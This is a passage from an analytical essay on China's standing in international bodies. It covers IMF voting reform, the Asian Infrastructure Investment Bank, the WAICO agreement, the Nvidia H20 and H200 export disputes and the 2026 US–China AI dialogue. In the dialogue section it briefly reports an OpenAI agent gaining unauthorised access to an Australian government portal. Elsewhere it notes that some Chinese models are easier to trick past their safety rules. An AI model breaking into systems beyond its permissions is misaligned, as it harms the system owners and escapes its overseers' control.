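| Japan | 6.2% | 6.1% | 6% |
| China | 3.8% | 6.1% | 15% |
| Germany | 5.8% | 5.3% | 4% |
| Britain | 4.3% | 4.0% | 4% |

The reform needed the approval of members holding 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States could hold it up alone, and did so for five years. President Obama's administration supported the deal it had negotiated, but Congress repeatedly left it out of spending and aid bills. Opponents mostly objected to exposing American taxpayers to the Fund's loans, and China's rank was a minor theme. Congress approved the reform in December 2015, and the new shares took effect on 26 January 2016.

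The United States was giving up 0.2 percentage points and keeping its veto, so the delay must have been hard to explain in Beijing. Even after the reform, China had slightly fewer votes than Japan, whose economy was by then less than half the size of China's. In 2023 the members agreed to raise all quotas again, but by the same proportion, which left China's share unchanged.

### A bank with fifty-seven founders

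Xi Jinping proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank on a visit to Indonesia in October 2013, in the third year of the delay. The Obama administration urged its allies to stay out. Britain applied anyway in March 2015, and an American official complained to the Financial Times about "constant accommodation" of China. Germany, France, Italy, Australia and South Korea soon followed, and the bank had 57 founding members. The United States and Japan did not join.

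China subscribed almost 30 billion of the bank's 100 billion dollars of capital. Votes mostly follow capital, so China started with 26 per cent of the votes. Major decisions, such as changing the bank's charter or electing its president, need three-quarters of the votes, so China can block them alone, as the United States can at the IMF. Chinese officials said at the time that this veto was a by-product of the rules and would disappear as more countries joined. The bank now has about twice as many members, but China still holds about 26 per cent of the votes.

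Two senior Americans blamed Congress for the new bank. Jack Lew, the treasury secretary, told a House committee in March 2015 that emerging economies were looking elsewhere because the United States had stalled the IMF reform. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, made a similar argument that June. Lew was still trying to persuade Congress to pass the reform, so he had a motive to make the delay sound damaging.

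The timing is evidence against the idea that China founded the bank because Congress delayed IMF reform. A Chinese think tank suggested an Asian infrastructure bank in April 2009, twenty months before the IMF's governors agreed on the reform that Congress delayed. The bank also does different work from the IMF, since it finances railways and power lines rather than rescuing governments in a currency crisis. Its nearest equivalent is the Asian Development Bank, where Japan and the United States each have more than twice China's votes and every president has been Japanese. If low rank did push China into founding a bank, its rank in the Asian Development Bank is a more likely cause than its rank in the IMF.

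China also had practical reasons. It held nearly 4 trillion dollars of foreign reserves, much of it in American government bonds that paid very little, and its steel and construction companies had more capacity than they could use at home. The Asian Development Bank had estimated that Asia would need 8 trillion dollars of infrastructure between 2010 and 2020, far more than existing lenders could provide.

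Prompt approval of the reform would have given China 6.1 per cent of the votes at the Fund. Its own bank gave it a veto, a headquarters in Beijing and a Chinese president, far more than any reform Congress could plausibly have passed. China would therefore probably have founded the bank anyway. The delay may have mattered more to the bank's reception, because Beijing could point to Congress's continuing inaction when it told prospective members that the old institutions would not make room.

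The bank has turned out less hostile to the existing order than Washington feared. It made many of its early loans jointly with the World Bank and other established lenders, and in March 2022 it suspended its business in Russia and Belarus. But in 2023 its Canadian head of communications resigned, alleging that Communist Party members dominated the bank. It denied this, and Canada froze its participation.

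### Half of a summit

Britain invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, despite objections from politicians in the governing party. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening, and China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in a declaration on the risks of the most advanced models. On the second day Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met a smaller group of like-minded governments and company heads, who agreed that governments would help test new models before release. China was not in that group, so it took part in the general discussion of AI's dangers but not in the summit's one practical arrangement.

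There was a security argument for including China in the larger group but not the smaller one, since testing a model before release requires access to it and most of the models were American. Whatever the motive, the decision ranked China below the countries that were in both groups.

Sometimes China itself held back. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, it attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement. In Paris in February 2025, it signed the final declaration, while the United States and Britain refused.

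In November 2024 the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, made up of government bodies that study and test advanced models. Its founding members were nine countries and the European Union. China had no such institute at the time, but neither did Kenya, a founding member, so this can't fully explain China's absence. In February 2025 several Chinese universities, laboratories and state-linked institutes presented the China AI Safety and Development Association in Paris as the country's counterpart. The association is more a coalition of existing organisations than a new testing agency. It gave foreign institutes a Chinese body to talk to but did not bring China into the network.

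China's plans for an AI body are older than the network. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, published two weeks before the Bletchley summit, already opposed "exclusive groups" and supported discussion of an international institution under the United Nations. As with the Tiangong space station, China had the ambition before it was excluded, and the exclusion may have strengthened that ambition.

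American withdrawal probably did more than exclusion to encourage China. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes how Chinese diplomacy, which once relied on exporting networks and equipment, now also tries to shape norms and institutions. Basu attributes China's confidence to its growing AI capabilities, its belief that its focus on development appeals to poorer countries, and Washington's retreat. The United States has cut its budget and staff for cyber diplomacy, and at the start of 2026 it left several international groupings concerned with digital rights and cyber security. If Basu is right, China was partly filling places that the United States had given up.

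### What the Shanghai agreement contains

Premier Li Qiang proposed the new organisation in Shanghai in July 2025. A few days later, *China's WAICO proposal and the reordering of global AI governance* (Xu, 2025), a commentary for Chinese state media, called the plan "a geopolitical signal". The signing took place on 16 July 2026, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended.

The international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), who gives the fullest account of the text, explains that WAICO has only two organs. A Council of all the members meets every year and makes decisions, which a Secretariat carries out. The Council elects its chair "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". At least two-thirds of the members must attend its meetings. The Council tries to decide by consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can pass a decision.

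With 38 members, the number China gave in November, the quorum is 26. If exactly 26 countries attend and all vote, 18 can pass a decision and nine can block one. If all 38 vote, a decision needs 26 votes. (Magliveras puts the smallest winning number for the original 29 signatories at 13, but two-thirds of a quorum of 20 is 14.) China has one vote, the same as Lesotho, and no veto.

| Body | China's share of the votes | Can China block a major decision alone? |
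|---|---|---|
| International Monetary Fund, after the reform | 6.1% | No |
| Asian Development Bank | About 5.5% | No |
| Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank | About 26% | Yes |
| WAICO, with 38 members | 2.6% | No |

On paper, China has less power in the AI organisation it founded than in the Fund it complained about. But China hosts the Secretariat and has by far the strongest AI industry of any member, so it is likely to have more power in practice than on paper, as the Soviet Union did in Intersputnik.

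Money could add to that influence. Members pay annual dues on a scale based on their classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services, and the Council may also consider how rich they are. The postal union has ten classes plus one for the least developed countries, so poor states should pay little. But WAICO can also accept contributions from companies, individuals and other governments, and earn revenue from projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which must not distort the organisation's purposes, but a few large Chinese donors could still end up paying for most of its work.

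One of WAICO's four purposes under the agreement is to address AI risks jointly and promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". The others are to make AI available to all, widen international cooperation and narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't. Its listed functions include training, matching members that need technology with members that can supply it, coordinating rules and technical standards, and encouraging open-source development. None of them involves testing models or inspecting laboratories, and its work is limited to civilian AI. By contrast, a post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, started from China's 2025 proposal and argued for a treaty body that could harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance.

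So WAICO could not currently hold China, or anyone else, to a limit on dangerous AI. Magliveras thinks it might later produce binding principles without a new treaty. But any member can leave with a year's notice.

### Who signed

The 29 original signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya and Serbia. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records. Adding the later eight, SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the members by region:

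| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, counting Russia | 13 | Iran, Vietnam, Brunei |
| Africa | 10 | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | Dominica |
| Europe | 2 | Georgia |

On 9 November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the AI organisation had 38 founding members, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, but did not name the newest one. China's legislature had ratified the agreement three days earlier, according to its published decision, making China the first country to do so. The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications, and Magliveras worries about what happens if the other countries are slow to ratify. With three members the quorum would be two, so China and one partner could take decisions in the name of a world organisation.

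No Western country signed, and India's World expects none to. Japan, South Korea and Singapore did not sign either, which is unsurprising. The absence of India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates is more telling, because they belong with China to the BRICS group of emerging powers and have no obvious loyalty to a Western bloc in AI. India wants to speak for developing countries itself, and may not want to do so through an organisation based in Shanghai.

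WAICO has a much narrower membership than the bank, which included most of Western Europe from the start. The bank offered rich countries a share in a sound investment and a chance of contracts for their companies, while WAICO mostly offers training and technology that they don't need. Relations between China and the West were also much worse in 2026 than in 2015, so the design of the two organisations can't explain all of the difference.

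### The American response

The United States has not responded directly to WAICO. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that American officials argued at a UN meeting on AI in early July that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan mentions international bodies mainly as places to "counter Chinese influence". At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, a White House adviser said the United States wanted the world to use American chips and models "from the bottom up".

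American critics of China's AI diplomacy are more concerned about markets than about rank. Two months before the signing, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, warned that the spread of Chinese regulatory standards would make it easier for Chinese companies to export their models and more expensive for American companies to operate abroad. WAICO could help spread those standards, since one of its functions is to coordinate technical standards, but its recommendations are not binding unless members agree otherwise.

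### A bid for leadership, or a voice for others

Xi told the Shanghai conference that WAICO answered the call of the Global South (the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America), according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres told the same audience that a few countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

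In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven leading international initiatives on AI governance, while Japan and six rich Western powers belonged to all of them. An equal vote and low dues are a reasonable offer to the governments of those 118 countries.

Those governments say they want mostly technology. When Ethiopia signed, its innovation ministry spoke of digital transformation and international technology cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). China's offers have so far been modest. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars over five years, according to Policy Circle's *China’s AI strategy is built for the world beyond America*. If all the places went to WAICO's other 37 members, each would get about 27 a year.

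The opposite reading appears in *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from the Slovak research institute CEIAS. Michael Caster of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 calls WAICO part of a strategy of building parallel institutions under Beijing's leadership. He thinks that, without having to replace existing bodies, it can train officials and build networks until China's approach, which puts state control of information above individual rights, seems normal, and that its members can then promote that approach elsewhere. Basu, writing before the signing, likewise expected China to use the organisation to agree on positions ahead of UN meetings.

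Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the institute, is less sure that WAICO is mainly about norms. She sees it as a way to group AI projects that China was already running with individual countries, and thinks it may serve China more by gaining it partners and opening markets for its models. She also thinks WAICO could improve safety by encouraging more rigorous testing as leading Chinese models spread. Studies have found some of these models easier to trick into ignoring their safety rules than comparable Western ones.

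Even sympathetic Chinese writers are open about the ambition to lead. In *China's Approach to AI Development and Governance*, Ren (2025) argues that developing countries deserve more voice and equal rights, but also says the organisation would give China "a leading role" in global governance. These aims are compatible, because other governments are more likely to accept China as a leader if they get something in return.

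The leadership reading explains more of what has happened so far, because China proposed the body, got it located in Shanghai and ratified first, while the benefits to others are still mostly promises. The members' equal votes are the best evidence against this reading. A few years of operation should make it clearer which reading is right. If the Council elects a strong chair from another large country, or adopts a standard that Chinese companies dislike, that will show that the members' equality has some practical effect.

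On either reading, WAICO is more than a response to exclusion. A full place in the Western-led safety network would have let China take part in testing arrangements, which WAICO doesn't provide, but it would not have made China the host of an organisation with dozens of developing countries as members. An invitation might have made China less inclined to describe the existing groupings as closed clubs, as Chinese analysts still do. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* reports that a Chinese institute compared WAICO, which it described as open and multilateral, with American export controls and exclusive small groups.

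### Could Washington take a seat in Shanghai?

The agreement is open to all states, so the United States could apply. It would need the approval of a Council in which China's partners have a large majority, and it would be joining under rules it did not help to write. It would have one of 39 votes, a larger share than the Soviet Union would have had in Intelsat but the same as Dominica, a Caribbean island with about 70,000 people. An administration that says it is winning the AI race would find those terms hard to defend to Congress.

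WAICO's location matters less than it seems. The United States belongs to organisations in Geneva and Vienna, and it accepted a Soviet chairman at IIASA, which it had helped to design. In WAICO, however, it would be joining its competitor's project late, and American plans for shared AI have usually put China in the same position.

Other obstacles probably matter more than status. The United States does not need WAICO's training courses or a Chinese supplier, and its government dislikes international AI rules regardless of who writes them. Even if WAICO moved to Geneva and chose an American chair, the United States would have little reason to join. The organisation would first need to do something useful to a leading AI power, such as sharing reports of dangerous failures in models that American and Chinese companies sell abroad.

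The United States would not need to be a member for that sort of work. The Council can grant observer status to any state, which would let American officials attend without accepting a vote equal to Dominica's or endorsing the founding text. Beijing could reasonably ask for something similar in return, perhaps a regular place for its safety association at meetings of the Western-led network. Sharing test results would be a separate and harder decision, because both governments would worry about what the results revealed. The two governments have also opened direct talks on AI, which require neither to join the other's organisation.

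## The Nvidia H20 chip offer to China, 2025

In July 2025, the United States agreed to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H20 AI chip, which it had blocked in April. The companies wanted the chip, but within weeks Chinese regulators were telling them not to order it. The Financial Times reported that Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, had insulted some of China's leaders in a television interview. If that was the reason, China turned down the offer because of how the United States described it.

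### Blocked in April, on sale again in July

Nvidia, which dominates the world market for AI chips, designed the H20 to be weak enough for export to China under American rules. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company that it would need a licence to sell even the H20 there. According to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, the government was concerned that the Chinese military would use the chips to develop AI.

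On 14 July Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant the licences. China had stopped exporting rare earths, the metals in many strong magnets, in retaliation for President Trump's tariffs. According to Fortune (2025), this pressure probably helped bring the chips back. Lutnick told reporters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets" (quoted in The Japan Times). So the United States wanted magnets in return for the chips, not restraint in AI, and Beijing could have told its public that it had forced the Americans to sell.

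On CNBC on 15 July, Lutnick said the United States did not sell China its best chips, "not our second best stuff, not even our third best", only its fourth best. He wanted to sell the Chinese enough that their developers would get "addicted to the American technology stack", meaning American chips and the software that goes with them. Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* links the talk of addiction to the Opium Wars, after which China had to legalise opium and lost Hong Kong to Britain.

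He was probably speaking to Americans. Within two weeks, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China and several leading Democratic senators had written to him objecting to the sale. Calling the H20 fourth-best answered them well, much as Churchill's remark about Germany's "luxury" fleet suited an audience in Glasgow.

About a week after the interview, according to TipRanks, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, gave large technology companies "window guidance", an informal instruction that they can't safely ignore. The regulator told them to place no new H20 orders until it had finished a national security review. On 31 July it summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited unnamed American experts, who supposedly said that Nvidia could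 track its chips and disable them remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such back door.

The state planning agency told companies to avoid all Nvidia chips, and the industry ministry privately repeated the internet regulator's warnings. Companies cancelled or sharply cut their H20 orders, although demand in July had been strong enough for Nvidia to ask its manufacturer, TSMC, to restart production.

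### What the Financial Times reported

The story of the insult comes from a Financial Times article of 21 August by Zijing Wu and Cheng Leng. *AIチップ輸出に立ちはだかる新たな壁* (2025), a post on サクッと読める英文ビジネスニュース, a Japanese blog about English-language business news, quotes the main passages. Citing "two people with knowledge of the latest regulatory decision-making", the newspaper reported that some of China's senior leaders found Lutnick's comments "insulting", which led policymakers to look for ways to stop companies from buying the chips. A person close to the policymakers also told the newspaper that Lutnick had given the regulators "one more reason to intensify its efforts" to promote Chinese chips.

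The two anonymous sources said the remarks caused the restrictions, whereas the person close to the policymakers said the remarks added to existing reasons. Most later accounts repeated the stronger claim. For instance, Il Sole 24 Ore's *China against Nvidia's Ai chips after Lutnick's 'offensive' statements* says that Lutnick's statements motivated Beijing's decision.

People who know how regulators reach decisions may not know what senior leaders feel. Regulators who wanted to promote Chinese chips also had a motive to play up the leaders' anger, because some in the government disagreed with them. Fudzilla's *China turns off Nvidia over loudmouth US trade chief*, which summarizes the article in full, says the commerce and foreign ministries were friendlier to Nvidia and had welcomed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, to Beijing in July.

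On the other hand, the sources were not repeating an official line, since in public China cited security and never said it felt insulted. The report is credible evidence that some leaders took offence and that regulators used that offence. It is weaker evidence that the regulators would otherwise have left the H20 alone.

### Three other reasons to stop buying

Taking offence, a status motive, is one of four reasons China could have had for refusing a profitable offer of H20 chips. The others are protecting its own chipmakers, guarding against American control of the chips, and holding out for better ones. Each motive should have left different evidence.

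| Main reason for refusing | When pressure on buyers should begin | How China should treat later offers |
|---|---|---|
| The insult | After 15 July 2025 | Accept them if the Americans word them politely |
| Domestic chips | Before July 2025, growing as Chinese chips improve | Refuse them unless Chinese supply falls short |
| Tracking or remote shut-off | Around May 2025, when US lawmakers proposed tracking | Refuse them until it can trust the chips |
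| Bargaining | When a better chip seems obtainable | Accept them once the better chip is on offer |

The timing is weaker evidence than it seems that Lutnick's insult prompted the guidance. The first guidance came a week after his interview, but the interview came one day after Nvidia said the H20 was returning. Regulators would have acted in the same week whether they objected to the chip itself or to what Lutnick said about it. They could hardly have discouraged H20 orders in May or June, when Washington was already blocking them.

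Chinese regulators had been urging companies to buy domestic chips for years. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had resisted, arguing that they could not keep up without Nvidia. The American ban in April led them to test chips from the Chinese makers Huawei and Cambricon more seriously, and they began to accept those chips for inference (running finished models), which is less demanding than training. Letting the H20 back in threatened to undo this shift, which was a good reason for regulators to step in that July rather than in 2024, when the H20 was freely on sale.

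The security fear also predates the interview. In May 2025 two members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have mechanisms for detecting smuggling. The Chinese regulator cited calls for such mechanisms when it summoned Nvidia. The bill had not advanced, and the regulator demanded Nvidia's explanation only after telling companies to stop ordering, so the review may partly have been a respectable way to present a decision it had already made. But Chinese companies had lost access to the H20 in April and regained it in July, so they had good reason to worry about depending on it.

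The events of 2025 support the bargaining explanation least. Some companies were waiting to see whether Washington would allow a weakened version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newer chip line. One person told the Financial Times that the regulators' guidance was still informal, which left room to change it as trade talks went on. But while the companies waited for a better Nvidia chip, the planning agency wanted them to buy no Nvidia chips at all.

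In September, China's internet regulator told companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market (Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges*). Lutnick's ranking had been about the H20, so if the government had been ready to buy until he spoke, it might have welcomed a different chip. If it was trying to build up its own industry, it would have treated the new chip much like the old one.

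### A better chip, more politely offered

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance. He said he had informed President Xi, who had "responded positively". The United States would take 25 per cent of the proceeds, compared with the 15 per cent of Nvidia's H20 revenue it had arranged to take in August.

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the detailed terms in January 2026 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials would consider each application individually instead of presuming refusal. Exports to China could not exceed half the number of the same chip sold to American customers, or delay any American order. Chinese buyers had to screen remote users of the chips, and an independent American laboratory had to test a sample from every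 shipment before it left the United States.

The rule's wording was more polite than Lutnick's remarks, but it still placed the United States above China. One of its stated grounds was "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority", and the stated aim of its conditions was to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. The laboratory tests could also have worried Chinese officials who feared tampering, because they added a step in which the chips were under American control.

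This time the American government approved the sales, but the Chinese government held back, requiring its planning agency to approve every purchase. In May 2026 Nvidia said it had still earned nothing from H200 sales in China. Huang accompanied Trump on a state visit to China, during which China reportedly added another Nvidia chip to its customs blacklist (Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*).

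Beijing relented somewhat in July. It told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI company DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of H200s if they said how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). They also had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do. By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, as Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported. The gap between what Washington would sell and what Beijing would let in was very large:

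| H200 chips | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Limit under American licences, for about ten Chinese companies | 1,000,000 |
| Requested by Chinese companies | More than 400,000 |
| Total Beijing was considering in July 2026 | Under 200,000 |
| Delivered to mainland China by mid-August 2026 | 20,000 |

Beijing wanted the companies to keep most of their licensed chips in Hong Kong, which did not have enough electricity to run them.

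The need for domestic chips best explains this pattern. China kept the H200 out while it hoped its own industry could meet demand, then let some in when its laboratories ran short of computing power. Analysts quoted by Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, thought the aim was to ease the shortage temporarily and give Chinese chipmakers more time. Resentment does not explain the change, because Lutnick was still commerce secretary in July 2026 and the chip was still not America's best.

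Bargaining could explain why China refused the H20, but not what it did afterward. If China was seeking a better chip, it had succeeded by December, yet it waited seven more months before allowing limited purchases of the H200. It might have been holding out for Blackwell chips, but it accepted some H200s without getting them. Beijing cited security again in 2026, but the conditions it reportedly set in July were about quantity and need. It probably worried about American control of the chips, but not enough to go without them during a shortage.

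### The restrictions of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at a way round the controls. Chinese companies had been training models on advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, except to data centres run by American companies.
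- Overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China must obtain American licences within 90 days or risk future export restrictions.
- The licence requirement exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies.

The rule sets a threshold of 12 million units of processing performance for some kinds of data-centre access (EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026)). About 760 H200s would reach it, while one large data centre can use more than 400,000 Blackwell chips. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen.

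China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop shipping its licensed Hopper data-centre chips, including the H200, to China (Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026)). The H200 offer had lasted less than a year from Trump's announcement.

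By then Lutnick was under attack in Washington for being too soft on China. The Treasury secretary said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under scrutiny over possible chip smuggling, but that Lutnick's department had not. The department stressed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule. Beijing would have benefited more from Lutnick's policy than from his colleagues', even though his remarks had caused the offence in 2025.

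Between April 2025 and November 2026, the United States blocked the H20, released it, offered the H200, and then closed off much of the computing power that Chinese companies rented abroad. These reversals gave China a stronger reason to build its own chips than Lutnick's television remarks did.

### What a change of wording could have done

Lutnick's remark was disrespectful, but it also revealed that the United States was selling the H20 to keep Chinese developers dependent, so the effect of his wording is hard to isolate. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, expressed much the same aim in August without insulting anyone. He said that Washington did not want a Chinese standard to become the world's, or Huawei to build a "digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's programme of foreign infrastructure projects. Even a Chinese regulator who cared nothing for national dignity would have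 had good reason to object to that strategy, however American officials phrased it.

The remark still did some harm. It gave the regulators an argument against ministries and companies that wanted the chips, and it made buying them look like submission, when Beijing could have presented the purchase as a bargaining success. The regulators stopped tests of the RTX Pro 6000D in mid-September. If they would have turned against the H20 by then anyway, the interview brought the refusal forward by about eight weeks. It may have mattered more if the anger in July helped the regulators win the argument for good, but their conduct in 2026 followed the supply of Chinese chips much more closely than the tone of American statements.

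We can't tell from this episode whether respectful wording would have led China to accept the H20. The H200 offer was announced in friendlier terms and met months of resistance, but it also differed in substance, with a better chip, a larger American cut and stricter conditions. Lutnick could have avoided the damage without weakening American policy by leaving out the ranking and the talk of addiction. But he would have had a weaker answer for the critics in Congress, who wanted to hear that China was getting something second-rate.

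## The United States–China AI dialogue of 2026

The American and Chinese governments also began to discuss the dangers of AI while they argued over chips. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. This is the closest the two countries have come to cooperating on AI as equals, but it is meant to reduce risk and does not yet include an offer of AI benefits. The United States did not promise China money, technology or access to models, and there is no sign that it asked China to halt or slow any AI project.

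### From Manhattan to the White House

The presidents agreed in Beijing in May that their governments should talk about AI. A few days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "two leading AI powers" needed to work together on governing the technology, according to the Chinese government's website.

The first talks took place in Manhattan on 20 September, in offices JPMorgan had lent the two delegations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent suggested that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Li called the talks "not bad", but Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the idea.

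This was the first dialogue on AI between the two countries in Trump's second term. China's commerce ministry called it the first between them, but American and Chinese officials had already held a round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Diplomats and technology officials held the 2024 talks, while this time AI came up within trade negotiations, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) shows. The trade negotiators were already meeting regularly and had their presidents' attention, which probably helped them reach agreement quickly. But a breakdown over tariffs could also end the AI talks.

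Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September for a three-day state visit. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the eight outcomes China published, the seventh of which concerns AI. The two sides agreed to establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", hold the next exchange in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the nearly identical terms that the White House published.

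Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government explained what counts as an incident or what each would have to tell the other. He notes that some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. But an AI incident is much harder to define than a missile launch. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June. It is unclear whether the United States would have to tell China about a case like that, which involved an American company and a third country. A rule covering only incidents that directly threatened the other side would probably exclude it, but if the rule covered every agent that broke into a government system, the two governments might be exchanging messages constantly.

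Chinese negotiators apparently knew that they had left the hard part for later. One of them told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to work on specifics in November. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the account set out three subjects for that round:

- a shared way of classifying AI risks, including what makes a risk "major";
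- rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report one;
- full Chinese participation in discussions of AI, and a hearing for more countries.

The second subject would add a duty to report incidents to what is otherwise a line of communication. Governments are also more likely to resist it than any other subject, because reporting an incident means admitting that they, or one of their companies, lost control of a system. The report might also show a competitor where that system is weak. If both governments had the same duty to report, the admission would be less humiliating, but the security risk would remain.

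### An hour in Shenzhen

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November that he expected the next summit to advance the new dialogue. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of them.

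Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. China's published summary of the meeting appears in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The summary does not mention an exchange of testing methods, a round of the dialogue or a promise about military AI.

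The Americans described firmer results. Trump told NBC that the leaders had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent announced an agreement on military AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

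Bessent gave two different accounts of this agreement. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would require a person to take part each time an AI-guided drone chose a target. He later said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would allow a general to order an attack and leave every later choice to machines. The second, narrower account is more plausible because armed forces on both sides are developing autonomous weapons.

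Biden and Xi set a precedent for such a promise in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the affirmation in their written accounts. Bessent's version would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but so far his statement is the only evidence for it. He may have read a military meaning into Xi's general statement about human control. The leaders may also have agreed on something more specific that Beijing chose not to publish.

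| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks on AI | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Exchange of testing practice | Bessent expected it before Shenzhen | Not in the Shenzhen readout |
| Humans in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | Xi said AI must stay under human control, without mentioning the military |
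| "Minimum guardrails" | Agreed but undefined, according to Trump | Not in the Shenzhen readout |

Only the first two points appear in both governments' written accounts, and both date from September.

It is doubtful that the November round took place as planned. In October, a reporter asked a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, and she referred the question to "the competent department", according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn. On 24 November, five days after the summit, Gilad Abiri still wrote in a Caixin column that the next dialogue was set for November, and did not mention that one had been held.

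The wording lets both governments say they kept to the schedule. China had promised an exchange "in" November and the White House one "by" November. According to The Korea Times, the White House was probably referring to the presidents' meeting. If so, the presidents' conversation could count as the November round. But it lasted an hour and also had to cover Taiwan, Iran, farm exports and drugs, so it can't have settled the reporting rules that the Chinese negotiators had put off.

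### Two names for one dialogue

The White House calls the new forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both names refer to the same technology. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, but Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake.

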